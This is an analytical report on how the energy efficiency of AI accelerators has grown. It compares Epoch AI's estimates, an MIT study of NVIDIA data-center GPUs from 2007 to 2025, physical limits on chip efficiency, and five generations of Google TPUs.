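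FP32 ratings understate tensor-core performance by a growing factor, so they distort the trend in efficiency as well as its level. The FP16 tensor-core rating is 8 times the FP32 rating on the V100, about 15 times on the H100 and 30 times on the B200. From the V100 to the A100, FP32 FLOP per watt fell slightly, although tensor-core FLOP per watt nearly doubled.

Epoch AI discussed the bias when it covered prices, but it had FP16 tensor-core ratings for only eight chips and gave no growth rate for them. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that tensor and ordinary operations belong in a single trend.

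### The estimate of 2024

Epoch AI later built a larger database of machine learning hardware, with over 100 accelerators at its launch and over 180 by November 2026. It includes chips used to train notable AI models, chips that major cloud companies rent out for machine learning, and chips clearly designed for machine learning, but it leaves out CPUs. The specifications come from datasheets. The database lists versions of the same chip separately and keeps tensor-core ratings apart from ordinary ones.

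In October 2024, Robi Rahman of Epoch AI estimated that leading machine learning hardware becomes 40 percent more efficient each year, which doubles its FLOP per watt about every two years. He listed Meta's MTIA, designed for Meta's own data centers, and NVIDIA's H100 as the most efficient chips in FP16 on tensor cores. The MTIA reached up to 2.1 trillion FLOP per joule and the H100 up to 1.4 trillion. He thought NVIDIA's upcoming Blackwell chips might be more efficient, depending on their power consumption.

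The ranking depends on which versions of a chip count as leading. Rahman's figure for the H100 matches the 700-watt version, while the 400-watt H100 NVL is about as efficient as MTIA. MTIA may not belong to the trend, which Rahman describes as covering GPUs and TPUs. The database lists MTIA under "Other", a category for a few experimental accelerators.

### Why leading chips give a shorter doubling time

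A trend fitted to the best chips can rise faster than one fitted to all chips, even if the typical chip improves at a constant rate. One reason is that the number of new chips a year grows, and the best of a larger group tends to be further above the trend. Suppose efficiencies scatter around the trend in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The best of three new chips would then typically have 1.8 times the trend efficiency, and the best of 20 about 3.6 times. If the number of new chips a year rose from three to 20 over 14 years, the efficiency of each year's best chip would grow by an extra factor of two, and a true doubling time of 3.0 years would look like 2.5.

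The other reason is the switch to tensor cores. For example, the doubling time between the GTX 580 and the A100 is 3.2 years if both chips are rated in FP32, but 1.4 years if the A100 is rated by its tensor cores. Rahman's estimate of two years lies between those figures.

Another of Rahman's estimates also suggests that the 40 percent includes such effects. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman put the growth in 16-bit speed at 36 percent a year and described tensor cores and new formats as additional improvements. If the same chips gained 36 percent a year in speed and 40 percent in efficiency, their power would have fallen by about 3 percent a year, but the TDP of the main training chips rose. If power instead grew 7 percent a year, as the 2023 study implies, a 36 percent gain in speed would mean that efficiency grew only about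 27 percent a year, doubling every 2.9 years.

The remaining growth, about 10 percent a year, would come from choosing leading chips and from tensor cores. Over 14 years it compounds to a factor of four, which the switch to tensor cores alone could account for. That switch adds no further growth once every chip has tensor cores. From the V100 to the B200, NVIDIA's data-center flagships doubled their FP16 tensor-core efficiency only about every 2.8 years.

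The FLOP per watt of the chips NVIDIA sells has also risen by less than 40 percent a year recently. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold about 226,000 A100s in the second quarter of 2022. It estimates that in the third quarter of 2024, NVIDIA sold about 791,000 H100s and H200s combined and 274,000 H20s, a slower version for China. Total rated computing capacity divided by total TDP rose 59 percent between the two quarters, or 23 percent a year. Without the H20s, the rate is 30 percent a year.

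### Chips released since the estimate

Epoch AI has not changed its estimate of roughly 40 percent a year. The figure is still in *AI energy use*, a page with entries up to September 2026, and in Epoch AI's November 2026 overview of AI chips, which also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years that doesn't match it. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard Epoch AI updated on November 5, 2026, has no entry for chip efficiency.

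The overview also puts the B200 at roughly three times the A100's computation per watt, which fits the longer doubling time better. The A100 came out in May 2020 and the B200 first shipped about four and a half years later, in late 2024. A threefold gain over that time is 28 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.8 years. Growth of 40 percent a year would have made the B200 4.5 times as efficient as the A100.

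Newer NVIDIA chips have fallen further behind. The next table starts both trends at the H100, which first shipped in October 2022, and uses Epoch AI's shipment dates for the two Blackwell chips. The B300 has the same dense FP16 rating as the B200, about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, and Del Sozzo and colleagues derive its TDP of 1,100 watts from the specifications of an eight-GPU server. For Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 generation, Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists an FP16 rating of 4,000 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, and *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a page by the cloud provider CUDO Compute, gives a TDP of 2,300 watts. Efficiencies are in trillions of FLOP per joule.

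| Chip | Years after the H100 | TDP (watts) | Dense FP16 efficiency | Trend at 40% a year | Trend doubling every 3.0 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 0 | 700 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| B200 | 2 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 2.77 | 2.24 |
| B300 | 2.7 | 1,100 | 2.05 | 3.50 | 2.64 |
| Rubin | 4 | 2,300 | 1.74 | 5.43 | 3.56 |

The B200 is almost exactly on the slower trend, and both later chips are below it. Rubin's power figure is less certain than the others. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* lists two power settings, of about 1,800 and 2,300 watts. At 1,800 watts, Rubin's rating would be 2.2 trillion FLOP per joule, still less than the B200's, and the chip might not run at full speed at that setting.

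NVIDIA put most of Rubin's improvement into smaller formats. CUDO Compute gives Rubin dense ratings of 17,500 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 and 35,000 trillion in FP4. At 2,300 watts, Rubin's FP8 efficiency is 2.7 times the H100's, or growth of 28 percent a year. Growth exceeds Rahman's 40 percent only if Rubin's FP4 efficiency is compared with the H100's FP8 efficiency, which gives 52 percent a year.

Google's chips may have kept up with the trend better than NVIDIA's. Jouppi and colleagues show a 5.6-fold gain in peak performance per watt between Google's training systems of 2023 and 2025. If the change to 8-bit arithmetic accounts for a factor of two, a 2.8-fold gain remains, compared with the 1.96-fold gain that 40 percent annual growth would give over two years. NVIDIA's results alone therefore don't show whether the best chip from any maker has fallen below the trend.

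### How long the gains could continue

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips could become before physics stops them. Their model adds up the energy that one 4-bit operation needs for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them:

FLOP per joule = 1 / (Q · S + C · L · N · V²)

Q is the energy used each time a transistor switches, and S is the number of switches per operation. C is the capacitance of a wire per meter, L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged per operation, and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues gave a range for each quantity.

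| Quantity | Range | Basis for the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Earlier estimates of the minimum for a reliable switch |
| Switches per operation (S) | 30 to 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier; a circuit with heavy overhead |
| Wires per operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 | At least one wire per switch |
| Wire length (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometers | Very small future transistors; an industry forecast for 2037 |
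| Capacitance (C) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per meter | A tenfold improvement; today's value |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | The lowest that seems practical; an industry forecast |

The estimate of Q starts from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information must release at least a few times 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A real transistor needs ten to a hundred times as much energy to hold its state reliably. The lower end of S comes from a multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch during an operation. Ho and colleagues left out leakage, the current that flows through idle transistors, because they calculated that it would add very little.

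They then drew random values from all the ranges, allowing for some correlation between them, and calculated the efficiency each time. (The range they print for wires alone appears to use V where the formula has V². With V², the range is 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.) The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They divided this by 16 to convert it to FP16, because a simple 16-bit multiplier has 16 times as many logic gates as a 4-bit one. That gave 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. They estimated a 50 percent chance that gains will end by that point.

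If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, a 207-fold improvement takes 16 years, or until 2038 counting from the H100's release. If efficiency doubles every 3.0 years, the same improvement takes 23 years. One standard deviation of uncertainty in the limit is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of 11 to 21 years at 40 percent a year. Chip makers might also stop well below the limit because further gains cost too much.

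Some of the room for improvement is in overhead. Ho and colleagues divided the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of FP16 operations it completes per clock cycle, which gives about 148,000 transistors per operation. A bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors are used for FP16, the chip has roughly ten times that many per operation. More specialized chips could reduce this overhead, but they would run fewer kinds of program.

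Dividing the 4-bit limit by 16 makes the limit look closer than the usual rule for real chips would, because under that rule going from 16 bits to 4 gains only a factor of four. Dividing by four instead would leave room for an 830-fold improvement on the H100, or 20 years of growth at 40 percent a year.

Industry forecasts imply a lower limit. Ho and colleagues took the upper ends of their ranges for wire length and voltage from an industry roadmap, which also expects no fall in capacitance over 15 years. With these values and 300 wires per operation, roughly the middle of the range, the energy needed to charge the wires would alone limit efficiency to about 11 times the H100's, after the same division by 16. At 40 percent growth a year, efficiency would reach that limit in about seven years. Ho and colleagues think transistors smaller than the roadmap's are physically possible, but most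 of their larger estimate depends on someone finding a way to make them, with lower voltages and shorter wires.

Ho and colleagues' limit applies to digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and turn nearly all the energy of each switch into heat. It doesn't cover analog chips, optical connections, computing inside memory or materials such as carbon nanotubes. They consider the assumption about heat the most important. Adiabatic circuits, which reuse part of the switching energy, could in principle exceed the limit, but using them would require substantial changes to chip design.

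## NVIDIA data-center GPUs from 2007 to 2025

The shortest published doubling times come from Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT, who studied 102 data-center GPUs that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025, from the Tesla C870 to the B300. They chose NVIDIA because it accounts for more than 90 percent of data-center GPU sales, and they chose data-center cards because new designs are more likely to appear in expensive products.

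The researchers picked the best of the 102 GPUs for each year, 18 chips in all, by the average of their FP16, FP32 and FP64 ratings. The FP16 rating dominates this average in recent years because it is by far the largest of the three. The ratings come mostly from NVIDIA's documents. NVIDIA has published less detail about its newest chips, so the researchers derived the figures for the B200 and B300 from the specifications of whole servers.

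### How FP32 and tensor-core ratings enter the FP16 series

Before the P100 of 2016, NVIDIA's GPUs had no circuits for FP16 and could only emulate it in software, so Del Sozzo and colleagues enter each older chip's FP32 rating as its FP16 rating. This is a fair record of the speed users could get, since the older chips did arithmetic no faster on shorter numbers. But it means that the series switches from FP32 to true FP16 ratings at the P100, which does FP16 at twice its FP32 speed, and this doubling counts as progress in FP16. Del Sozzo and colleagues acknowledge that this might look like a bias, but reply that they do not assume formats will keep shrinking and that the older chips did handle 16-bit numbers this way.

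Del Sozzo and colleagues also use a chip's tensor-core rating in place of its ordinary rating when it has one. They do not add the two because a chip cannot reach both at once. The switch comes with the V100 in 2017 for FP16 and with the A100 in 2020 for FP32. The A100's tensor cores accept TF32, which they count as FP32 although it keeps only 10 of FP32's 23 fraction bits.

Epoch AI lists the V100 at about 16 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, 31 trillion in FP16 on ordinary units and 125 trillion in FP16 on tensor cores. The shorter format gives a factor of two and the tensor cores a further factor of four, for a combined factor of eight. On the A100, moving from ordinary FP32 to TF32 on tensor cores also gives a factor of eight. The FP16 and FP32 series therefore both include an eightfold gain, which comes in two stages for FP16 and in a single step for FP32.

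From the C870 to the B300, FP32 FLOP per watt on ordinary units rose about 36-fold, or 22 percent a year. With the B300's TF32 rating, which applies to its tensor cores, instead of its FP32 rating, the gain is about 500-fold, or 41 percent a year.

### Growth per watt by format

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP16 FLOP per watt grew by 55.4 percent a year among each year's best chips, doubling every 1.57 years. They plot most of their other per-watt rates but don't state them in the text. The table gives these rates as whole percentages, calculated by dividing each quantity's growth factor by that of TDP (for FP16, 1.687 ÷ 1.086).

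| Quantity per watt | Yearly best chips, growth per year | Doubling time (years) | All 102 GPUs, growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, dense | 55.4% | 1.57 | 55% | 1.6 |
| FP16, sparse | not fitted | | 65% | 1.4 |
| FP32 or TF32, dense | 45% | 1.9 | 45% | 1.9 |
| FP32 or TF32, sparse | not fitted | | 54% | 1.6 |
| FP64, chips with many FP64 units | 30% | 2.6 | 34% | 2.4 |
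| FP64, chips with few FP64 units | not fitted | | 14% | 5.19 |
| Memory capacity | 20% | 3.9 | 18% | 4.2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.4% | 3.92 | 17% | 4.4 |

The shortest doubling time in the table, about 1.4 years, depends on counting sparsity, which only chips from 2020 onward support. Counting it steepens the trend by doubling the later ratings, but this doubling is also a one-time gain.

The longest doubling time, 5.19 years, is for FP64 on chips with eight or fewer FP64 units in each streaming multiprocessor. Del Sozzo and colleagues split the chips at eight because the number of units differs so much between NVIDIA's designs. The A100 has 32 per multiprocessor, while the A40 has two.

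The split also hides a recent decline in FP64 performance. FP64 speed among the yearly best chips peaked with the H100 in 2022, at 67 trillion FLOP/s. The B300 has too few FP64 units to be in the group of chips with many, and the trend for the yearly best chips also excludes it. It is rated at about 1.25 trillion FP64 FLOP/s, or 1.1 billion FLOP per joule, roughly half the efficiency of the C2070, NVIDIA's best data-center chip of 2011.

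### Why the first and last chips give a slower rate

The C870 is rated at 0.35 trillion FLOP/s with a TDP of 171 watts, or 2.0 billion FLOP per joule. The B300 is rated at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s with a TDP of 1,100 watts, or 2,045 billion FLOP per joule. Efficiency rose about 1,000-fold in 18 years, or 47 percent a year, doubling every 1.8 years. At 55.4 percent a year, it would have risen about 2,800-fold. Epoch AI lists a higher rating for the B300, 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, but using it raises the annual growth rate between the two GPUs only to 48 percent.

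The 47 and 55.4 percent figures differ because of the shape of the series. Del Sozzo and colleagues name the 18 chips and plot them, but don't list their individual ratings. A regression on the chips' published specifications gives the same 55.4 percent a year and the same average efficiency of 0.62 trillion FLOP per joule. The next table compares 11 of the chips with the fitted line. For chips before the P100, the FP16 rating is the same as the FP32 rating.

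| Chip | Year | FP16 rating (trillion FLOP/s) | TDP (watts) | Efficiency (billion FLOP per joule) | Fitted line | Chip ÷ line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C870 | 2007 | 0.35 | 171 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| C2070 | 2011 | 1.03 | 238 | 4.3 | 10 | 0.4 |
| K10 | 2012 | 4.58 | 225 | 20 | 16 | 1.3 |
| M60 | 2015 | 9.65 | 300 | 32 | 59 | 0.5 |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 300 | 71 | 91 | 0.8 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 | 417 | 142 | 2.9 |
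| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 780 | 533 | 1.5 |
| H100 SXM | 2022 | 989 | 700 | 1,413 | 1,287 | 1.1 |
| H100 NVL | 2023 | 835 | 400 | 2,088 | 2,000 | 1.0 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 3,109 | 0.7 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 1,100 | 2,045 | 4,832 | 0.4 |

Tensor cores raised the V100's efficiency to almost three times the regression line's value. Each year's best chip since then has been lower relative to the line than the one before, and the B300's efficiency is less than half the line's 2025 value. An endpoint calculation gives the B300 full weight, but the regression is also fitted to the low cluster of chips before 2017 and the high cluster just after, which makes it steeper.

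Fitting the two periods separately gives slower growth in each than the single regression's 55.4 percent a year. Efficiency grew by 48 percent a year for chips up to 2016, doubling every 1.8 years, and by 28 percent a year for those from 2017 on, doubling every 2.8 years. The single regression gives a higher rate because it spreads the jump in efficiency between the two periods over 18 years.

The usual measure of fit shows none of this. The line accounts for 96 percent of the variation in the logarithm of efficiency, but almost any series that climbs 1,000-fold with few reversals will score that high, even if its growth rate changes. The confidence intervals don't help either, because they measure how precisely the data determine the slope on the assumption that a straight line is the right shape.

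The slowdown at the end partly reflects which chips were each year's best. The B300 is rated slightly less efficient than the H100 NVL, a 400-watt card for a standard server slot. The comparison with the 700-watt H100 is more favorable. The B300 delivers 45 percent more FLOP per watt, but over three years that is a gain of 13 percent a year, still far below the fitted rate.

### Power per chip

The TDP of each year's best chip grew by 8.6 percent a year, doubling every 8.45 years, but growth was faster after 2017. TDP rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 300 by 2014 and was still 300 for the V100 in 2017. It then rose to 400 watts for the A100, 700 for the H100, 1,000 for the B200 and 1,100 for the B300. Calculated from the endpoints of each period, growth was 6 percent a year up to the V100 and 18 percent a year after it.

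Higher power has therefore contributed much more to recent speed gains than to earlier ones. Between the C870 and the V100, the FP16 rating rose about 360-fold while TDP less than doubled. On a logarithmic scale, higher power accounts for about a tenth of that gain. Between the V100 and the B300, the rating rose 18-fold and TDP 3.7-fold, so higher power accounts for nearly half.

Some of the recent rise in FLOP/s per GPU comes from counting two pieces of silicon, or dies, as one GPU. NVIDIA joins the two dies in each B200 and B300 so closely that they work as a single GPU, and Del Sozzo and colleagues treat them as one. Adding a second identical die doubles both speed and power, so it raises FLOP/s without changing FLOP per watt. But each B200 die is also more efficient than the H100's single die. It has a TDP of 500 watts and a rating of 1,125 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 700 watts and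 989 trillion for the H100, which makes it 14 percent faster on 29 percent less power.

The slower growth rate of 4.6 percent a year across all 102 GPUs fits the individual cards poorly. Their TDPs range from 60 to 1,100 watts, and release date explains only 16 percent of the variation.

AMD has raised power even more than NVIDIA. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the two companies' best data-center GPUs and find that AMD's MI355X of 2025 is 1.12 times as fast as NVIDIA's B300 in FP16, with 1.27 times the TDP. The MI355X's rated FLOP per watt is therefore about 12 percent lower. In 2017, when NVIDIA had tensor cores and AMD had no equivalent, NVIDIA's chip was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's.

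### Memory bandwidth per watt

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from its main memory each second, grew by 29.6 percent a year for the yearly best chips. Bandwidth per watt grew by 19.4 percent a year, doubling every 3.92 years. The C870 could move 0.45 gigabytes per joule and the B300 can move 7.0, a 16-fold gain. Rated FP16 arithmetic per joule rose 1,000-fold over the same period.

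Dividing a GPU's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations a program must do on each byte it fetches to keep the arithmetic units busy. The C870 needed 4.5 operations per byte, while the B300 needs 292, or 584 for every 16-bit number. Programs that multiply large matrices can reach this, but for programs that cannot, bandwidth per watt is the better guide to how much work they get from a joule. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that memory could keep GPUs from reaching their peak speed on such programs. The ratio has stopped rising among the top GPUs, though, as the H100 already needed about 295 operations per byte.

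The largest single improvement came in 2016, when NVIDIA began using high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in its data-center GPUs. The fastest P100 moves 732 gigabytes per second, more than twice as much as any card of the previous generation. Across the full dataset, the bandwidth of chips with HBM grew by 26.8 percent a year, about 14 percentage points faster than that of chips with GDDR, the memory used on graphics cards. Bandwidth per watt grew at much more similar rates for the two types because chips with HBM also use more power.

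Epoch AI found slower growth in 47 machine learning chips, whose bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years. Its rates for speed and efficiency imply that the chips' power grew by about 7 percent a year, in which case bandwidth per watt doubled only about every seven years. The set includes graphics cards with GDDR memory and ends in 2023, before the two-die chips, which have more than twice the H100's bandwidth.

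The energy needed to move data may limit further gains in bandwidth per watt. At 5 picojoules per bit, a rough estimate from Ho and colleagues, the B300's memory would use 308 watts at full speed, or 28 percent of the GPU's TDP. HBM probably needs somewhat less energy per bit. But if the figure stayed at 5 picojoules, a chip could move at most 25 gigabytes per joule, even if it spent all its power on memory. If bandwidth per watt kept growing at 19.4 percent a year, it would reach that limit about seven years after the B300.

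### One trend or two

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their growth rates with Epoch AI's for speed and price, but not for FLOP per watt. They find that dense FP16 speed grew 62 percent a year across all 102 GPUs, against 36 percent in Epoch AI's data, and that FP32 speed grew 51 percent a year, against 28 percent. Their rates for FLOP per watt are also higher than Epoch AI's. They find 55 percent a year for FP16, against the 40 percent that Epoch AI estimated for leading chips in 2024, and 45 percent for FP32, against 26 percent in Epoch AI's 2023 study.

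Del Sozzo and colleagues give two explanations. First, Epoch AI's data cover about 170 devices from many companies, so rarely used chips affect the trend as much as the ones most AI developers buy. Second, Epoch AI fits ordinary and tensor-core arithmetic separately, whereas they argue for one series because the two kinds of unit compete for space on the chip. When NVIDIA removes ordinary units to make room for tensor cores, a trend in ordinary arithmetic shows a decline, even though the chip has become better at what its buyers want.

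The way people use the chips is another reason for pooling, because a rating that leaves out tensor cores now describes a small part of what the chips do. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), a paper on monitoring large groups of GPUs, treats tensor-core activity as the main sign of how hard a GPU is working on modern AI programs.

Del Sozzo and colleagues use the B300 as their example of this trade, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. NVIDIA removed most of its FP64 units, yet its dense FP16 rating in the paper's data is the same as the B200's. If the freed space went to tensor arithmetic, it went to shorter formats. FP64 units and tensor arithmetic do compete for space, but the gain doesn't appear in the FP16 series that the paper pools.

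Before this criticism appeared, Epoch AI had already separated two sources of GPU improvement when it introduced its hardware database. Raw operations per second had grown by around 20 percent a year, and tensor cores and shorter number formats had added further gains. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that tensor-core FP16 was on average about eight times as fast as FP32 on the same chip. FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress at that rate. Unlike a pooled trend, separate series show how much of the improvement came from each source.

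Epoch AI's data do not fully separate tensor cores from ordinary units. The FP16 series behind the 36 percent figure is supposed to exclude tensor cores, and it lists the H100 at 130 trillion FLOP/s. But it lists the B200 at 2,200 trillion, the same as in the tensor-core series. Ordinary units could not plausibly have become 17 times faster in a year and a half, so this is almost certainly the tensor-core rating. The FP16 series also lists AMD's MI300X at 1,300 trillion, the same as for its matrix units. The true growth rate for ordinary FP16 is probably below 36 percent. In a later study of cost, Epoch AI deliberately pooled the two kinds of unit, rating each chip by its best format.

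Among NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, FP16 FLOP per watt on ordinary units rose from 70 billion for the P100 to about 190 billion for the H100, doubling every four and a half years. On tensor cores, it has doubled every 2.8 years since 2017. Because these figures cover only NVIDIA's GPUs, Epoch AI's wider choice of devices cannot explain why both doubling times are so much longer than 1.57 years. Most of the difference comes from joining the ordinary-unit and tensor-core series.

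### Whether the arrival of tensor cores belongs in the trend

Tensor cores gave buyers a real gain in efficiency, so a record of the best chip each year should include it. FLOP per watt had also jumped 4.7-fold between the C2070 of 2011 and the K10 of 2012, when NVIDIA moved to smaller transistors and a larger number of slower arithmetic units. The K10 also had very few FP64 units, so it gave up performance in one format for performance in another, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe. If such gains arrive every few years, a smooth line through them is a reasonable summary, and leaving out the largest one would understate progress.

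There has been no similar jump in FP16 FLOP per watt since the V100. Over the next eight years it grew by only 28 percent a year, even though NVIDIA enlarged its tensor cores three times and shrank its transistors several times.

A compromise fits a single growth rate to all 18 chips but allows one sudden jump between 2016 and 2017. This gives growth of 39 percent a year, a doubling time of 2.1 years, and a jump of about fourfold. The growth rate is close to Epoch AI's 40 percent, though the match may be a coincidence because the two fits use different chips. This rate still overstates recent growth because it averages faster growth before 2016 with slower growth after 2017.

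The endpoint rate of 47 percent a year describes the total gain since 2007 better than 55.4 percent, which overstates that gain almost threefold. The rate since 2017, 28 percent a year, is more relevant to a forecast. Over five years, efficiency would increase ninefold at 55.4 percent a year, but only 3.4-fold at 28 percent.

### Reasons to doubt that the rates will last

Del Sozzo and colleagues do not expect the trends they found to continue at the same pace, despite the large gains NVIDIA has promised for its next chips. They think many of the improvements came from short-term solutions, such as shorter number formats and multi-die GPUs, that may soon bring diminishing returns.

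Shorter formats lose accuracy, and a number cannot have fewer than one bit. Converting a model to a shorter format also takes extra computation, and the methods often suit only one kind of data. The FP16 series has already had its gain from shorter formats, because the move from FP32 happened in 2016. Multi-die GPUs add speed mainly by adding silicon and power, so they do little to raise FLOP per watt.

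NVIDIA has also been making room for AI arithmetic by cutting FP64, and the B300 has little FP64 left to cut. Memory is also a concern because arithmetic has grown faster than memory bandwidth for most of the period, and Del Sozzo and colleagues expect a shortage of memory chips to widen the gap by raising prices.

NVIDIA's Rubin, the first chip after the dataset ends, supports the doubt. If the dataset's trend line for each year's best chips were extended by one year, it would reach 7.5 trillion FLOP per joule in 2026. Rubin's listed FP16 rating works out to 1.7 to 2.2 trillion, depending on its power setting.

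## Google's TPUs from 2017 to 2025

Google's TPUs provide a second data-center series for the years when NVIDIA's efficiency growth slowed. Google designed them almost entirely for neural networks, and their matrix units, called systolic arrays, do most of the arithmetic. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version, whose matrix unit is a grid of 256 by 256 cells. The chip loads one of the network's weights into each cell and then feeds input values in from the left edge. Each cell multiplies the incoming value by its weight, adds the product to a running total, and passes the value to the next cell. The chip therefore reads each input value from memory once and uses it in 256 multiplications, which saves energy.

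Google has kept the same basic design since the TPU v2 of 2017. In their 2026 paper, Jouppi and colleagues write that every training TPU up to Ironwood, the seventh generation, has two large cores, and that Google has mostly made the parts larger or used more of them instead of adding new kinds. For most of that time Google was also the only buyer. It put the chips in its own data centers and rented some of them out, so the series has no gaming cards and little of the product segmentation that complicates NVIDIA's.

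Google began selling TPUs with the Ironwood generation. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to more than a million of them, including about 400,000 that it is buying outright. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports nearly 100 TPU customers, some with TPUs in their own data centers.

### The 30-fold claim for TPU v1

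Google announced the first TPU in May 2016. In a 2017 paper, Jouppi and colleagues reported measuring its performance per watt at 30 times that of contemporary GPUs and 80 times that of contemporary CPUs.

TPU v1 could only run networks that were already trained. It had 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit whole numbers and a peak of 92 trillion operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues compared it with NVIDIA's K80 GPU and an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU, both of which Google was using in the same data centers in 2015. The GPU and CPU ran the networks in floating point.

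The test programs were six of Google's own applications, which represented 95 percent of the TPU's work. Two were convolutional networks, the kind often used for images, and these made up 5 percent of the work. The rest were simpler layered networks and recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text. Many of the applications had users waiting for an answer. One had to answer 99 percent of requests within about 7 milliseconds, which left no time to collect a large batch of inputs. Under this limit, the K80 ran that application at 37 percent of its best speed, and the TPU ran it at 80 percent of its own.

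| TPU v1 compared with | Performance per watt, without the host server's power | With the host server's power |
|---|---|---|
| K80 GPU | 25 to 29 times | 14 to 16 times |
| Haswell CPU | 41 to 83 times | 17 to 34 times |

The lower number in each range is the geometric mean of the six applications, and the higher one weights each application by how much Google used it. The 30-fold claim is the top of the more favorable GPU range, and it can be derived from speed and power. The TPU was 15.3 times as fast as one of the K80's two dies. After subtracting the host's share of server TDP, each TPU accounted for 89 watts and each K80 die for 167. The TPU's speed advantage ranged from none on one recurrent network to 60-fold on one of the layered networks.

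Some of the TPU's advantage over the CPU came from using 8-bit arithmetic. One network ran about 3.5 times as fast on the CPU after Google rewrote it to use 8-bit arithmetic. A similar gain on all six networks would have cut the TPU's lead from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

NVIDIA's later P40 gives a rough idea of the effect for GPUs. It does 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 250 watts, or 188 billion per joule. TPU v1, with a TDP of 75 watts, is rated at 1,227 billion per joule, which is 66 times the K80's floating-point rating but only 6.5 times the P40's 8-bit rating. The P40 also had much smaller transistors, and Google could not have bought it in early 2015. Jouppi and colleagues reply that nobody knew what fraction of its peak speed the P40 would reach within Google's response-time limits, and that faster memory would have tripled the TPU's performance for another 10 watts.

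"In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" also addresses the objection that the K80's boost clock was switched off. Turning it on for one network raised performance 1.4-fold and power 1.3-fold, which improved performance per watt by only about 10 percent. A light workload reduces the TPU's lead in performance per watt more. At a tenth of full load on one convolutional network, the TPU still drew 88 percent of its full-load power and the K80 drew 66 percent, so the lead would be about a quarter smaller.

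TPU v1 is a poor starting point for a trend because it was so specialized. Its rated 8-bit efficiency is 43 percent of the H100's, though the H100 came out seven years later and can also train networks. In practice, TPU v1 averaged only 21 trillion operations per second out of a peak of 92 trillion, mainly because its memory was slow.

### Five generations of training chips

The 2026 series starts with TPU v2, Google's first chip for training. Jouppi and colleagues calculate the efficiency of whole supercomputers, which Google calls pods, by dividing a pod's peak FLOP/s by its TDP. A pod had 256 chips in 2017 and 9,216 in 2025.

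The table shows their results relative to v2, and again with Ironwood rated in BF16, like the other chips. Power per chip is each pod's relative TDP divided by its relative number of chips.

| TPU | Year | Peak BF16 per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Power per chip (v2 = 1) | Published efficiency (v2 = 1) | Efficiency in BF16 (v2 = 1) | Growth per year since the previous chip, in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
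| v2 | 2017 | 46 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| v3 | 2018 | 123 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 80% |
| v4 | 2021 | 275 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 40% |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 3% |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 3.4 | 29.3 | 14.6 | 68% |

The published 29.3-fold gain over eight years is about 53 percent a year. Ironwood's rating of 4,614 trillion FLOP/s per chip is for FP8, which accounts for a factor of two. Without that factor, the gain is 14.6-fold, or 40 percent a year, with a doubling time of 2.1 years. The correction affects only the last step, from v5p to Ironwood, because the paper lists the same peak for v5p in both formats.

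That 40 percent matches Rahman's estimate for leading machine learning hardware, but it is approximate. A regression through all five BF16 values gives 35 percent a year, or a doubling time of 2.3 years. The dates are also given only in whole years, and if the true interval between v2 and Ironwood were half a year longer or shorter, the endpoint rate would be 37 or 43 percent.

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs improved much less over the same eight years. From the V100 to the B300, dense FP16 efficiency rose 4.9-fold, or 22 percent a year. Part of the difference comes from the starting points, since the V100 was already far above NVIDIA's earlier trend. The TPU figures are relative to TPU v2, so they don't establish whether Ironwood is more efficient than the B300.

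### Why the steps are so uneven

From v4 to v5p, efficiency rose by only 6 percent in two years, although each chip became 67 percent faster. Both chips have eight matrix units of 128 by 128 cells, so the extra speed must have come from a faster clock. The peak ratings imply that clock speed rose from about 1.05 to 1.75 GHz. A faster clock saves no energy per operation, and power per chip rose by about half.

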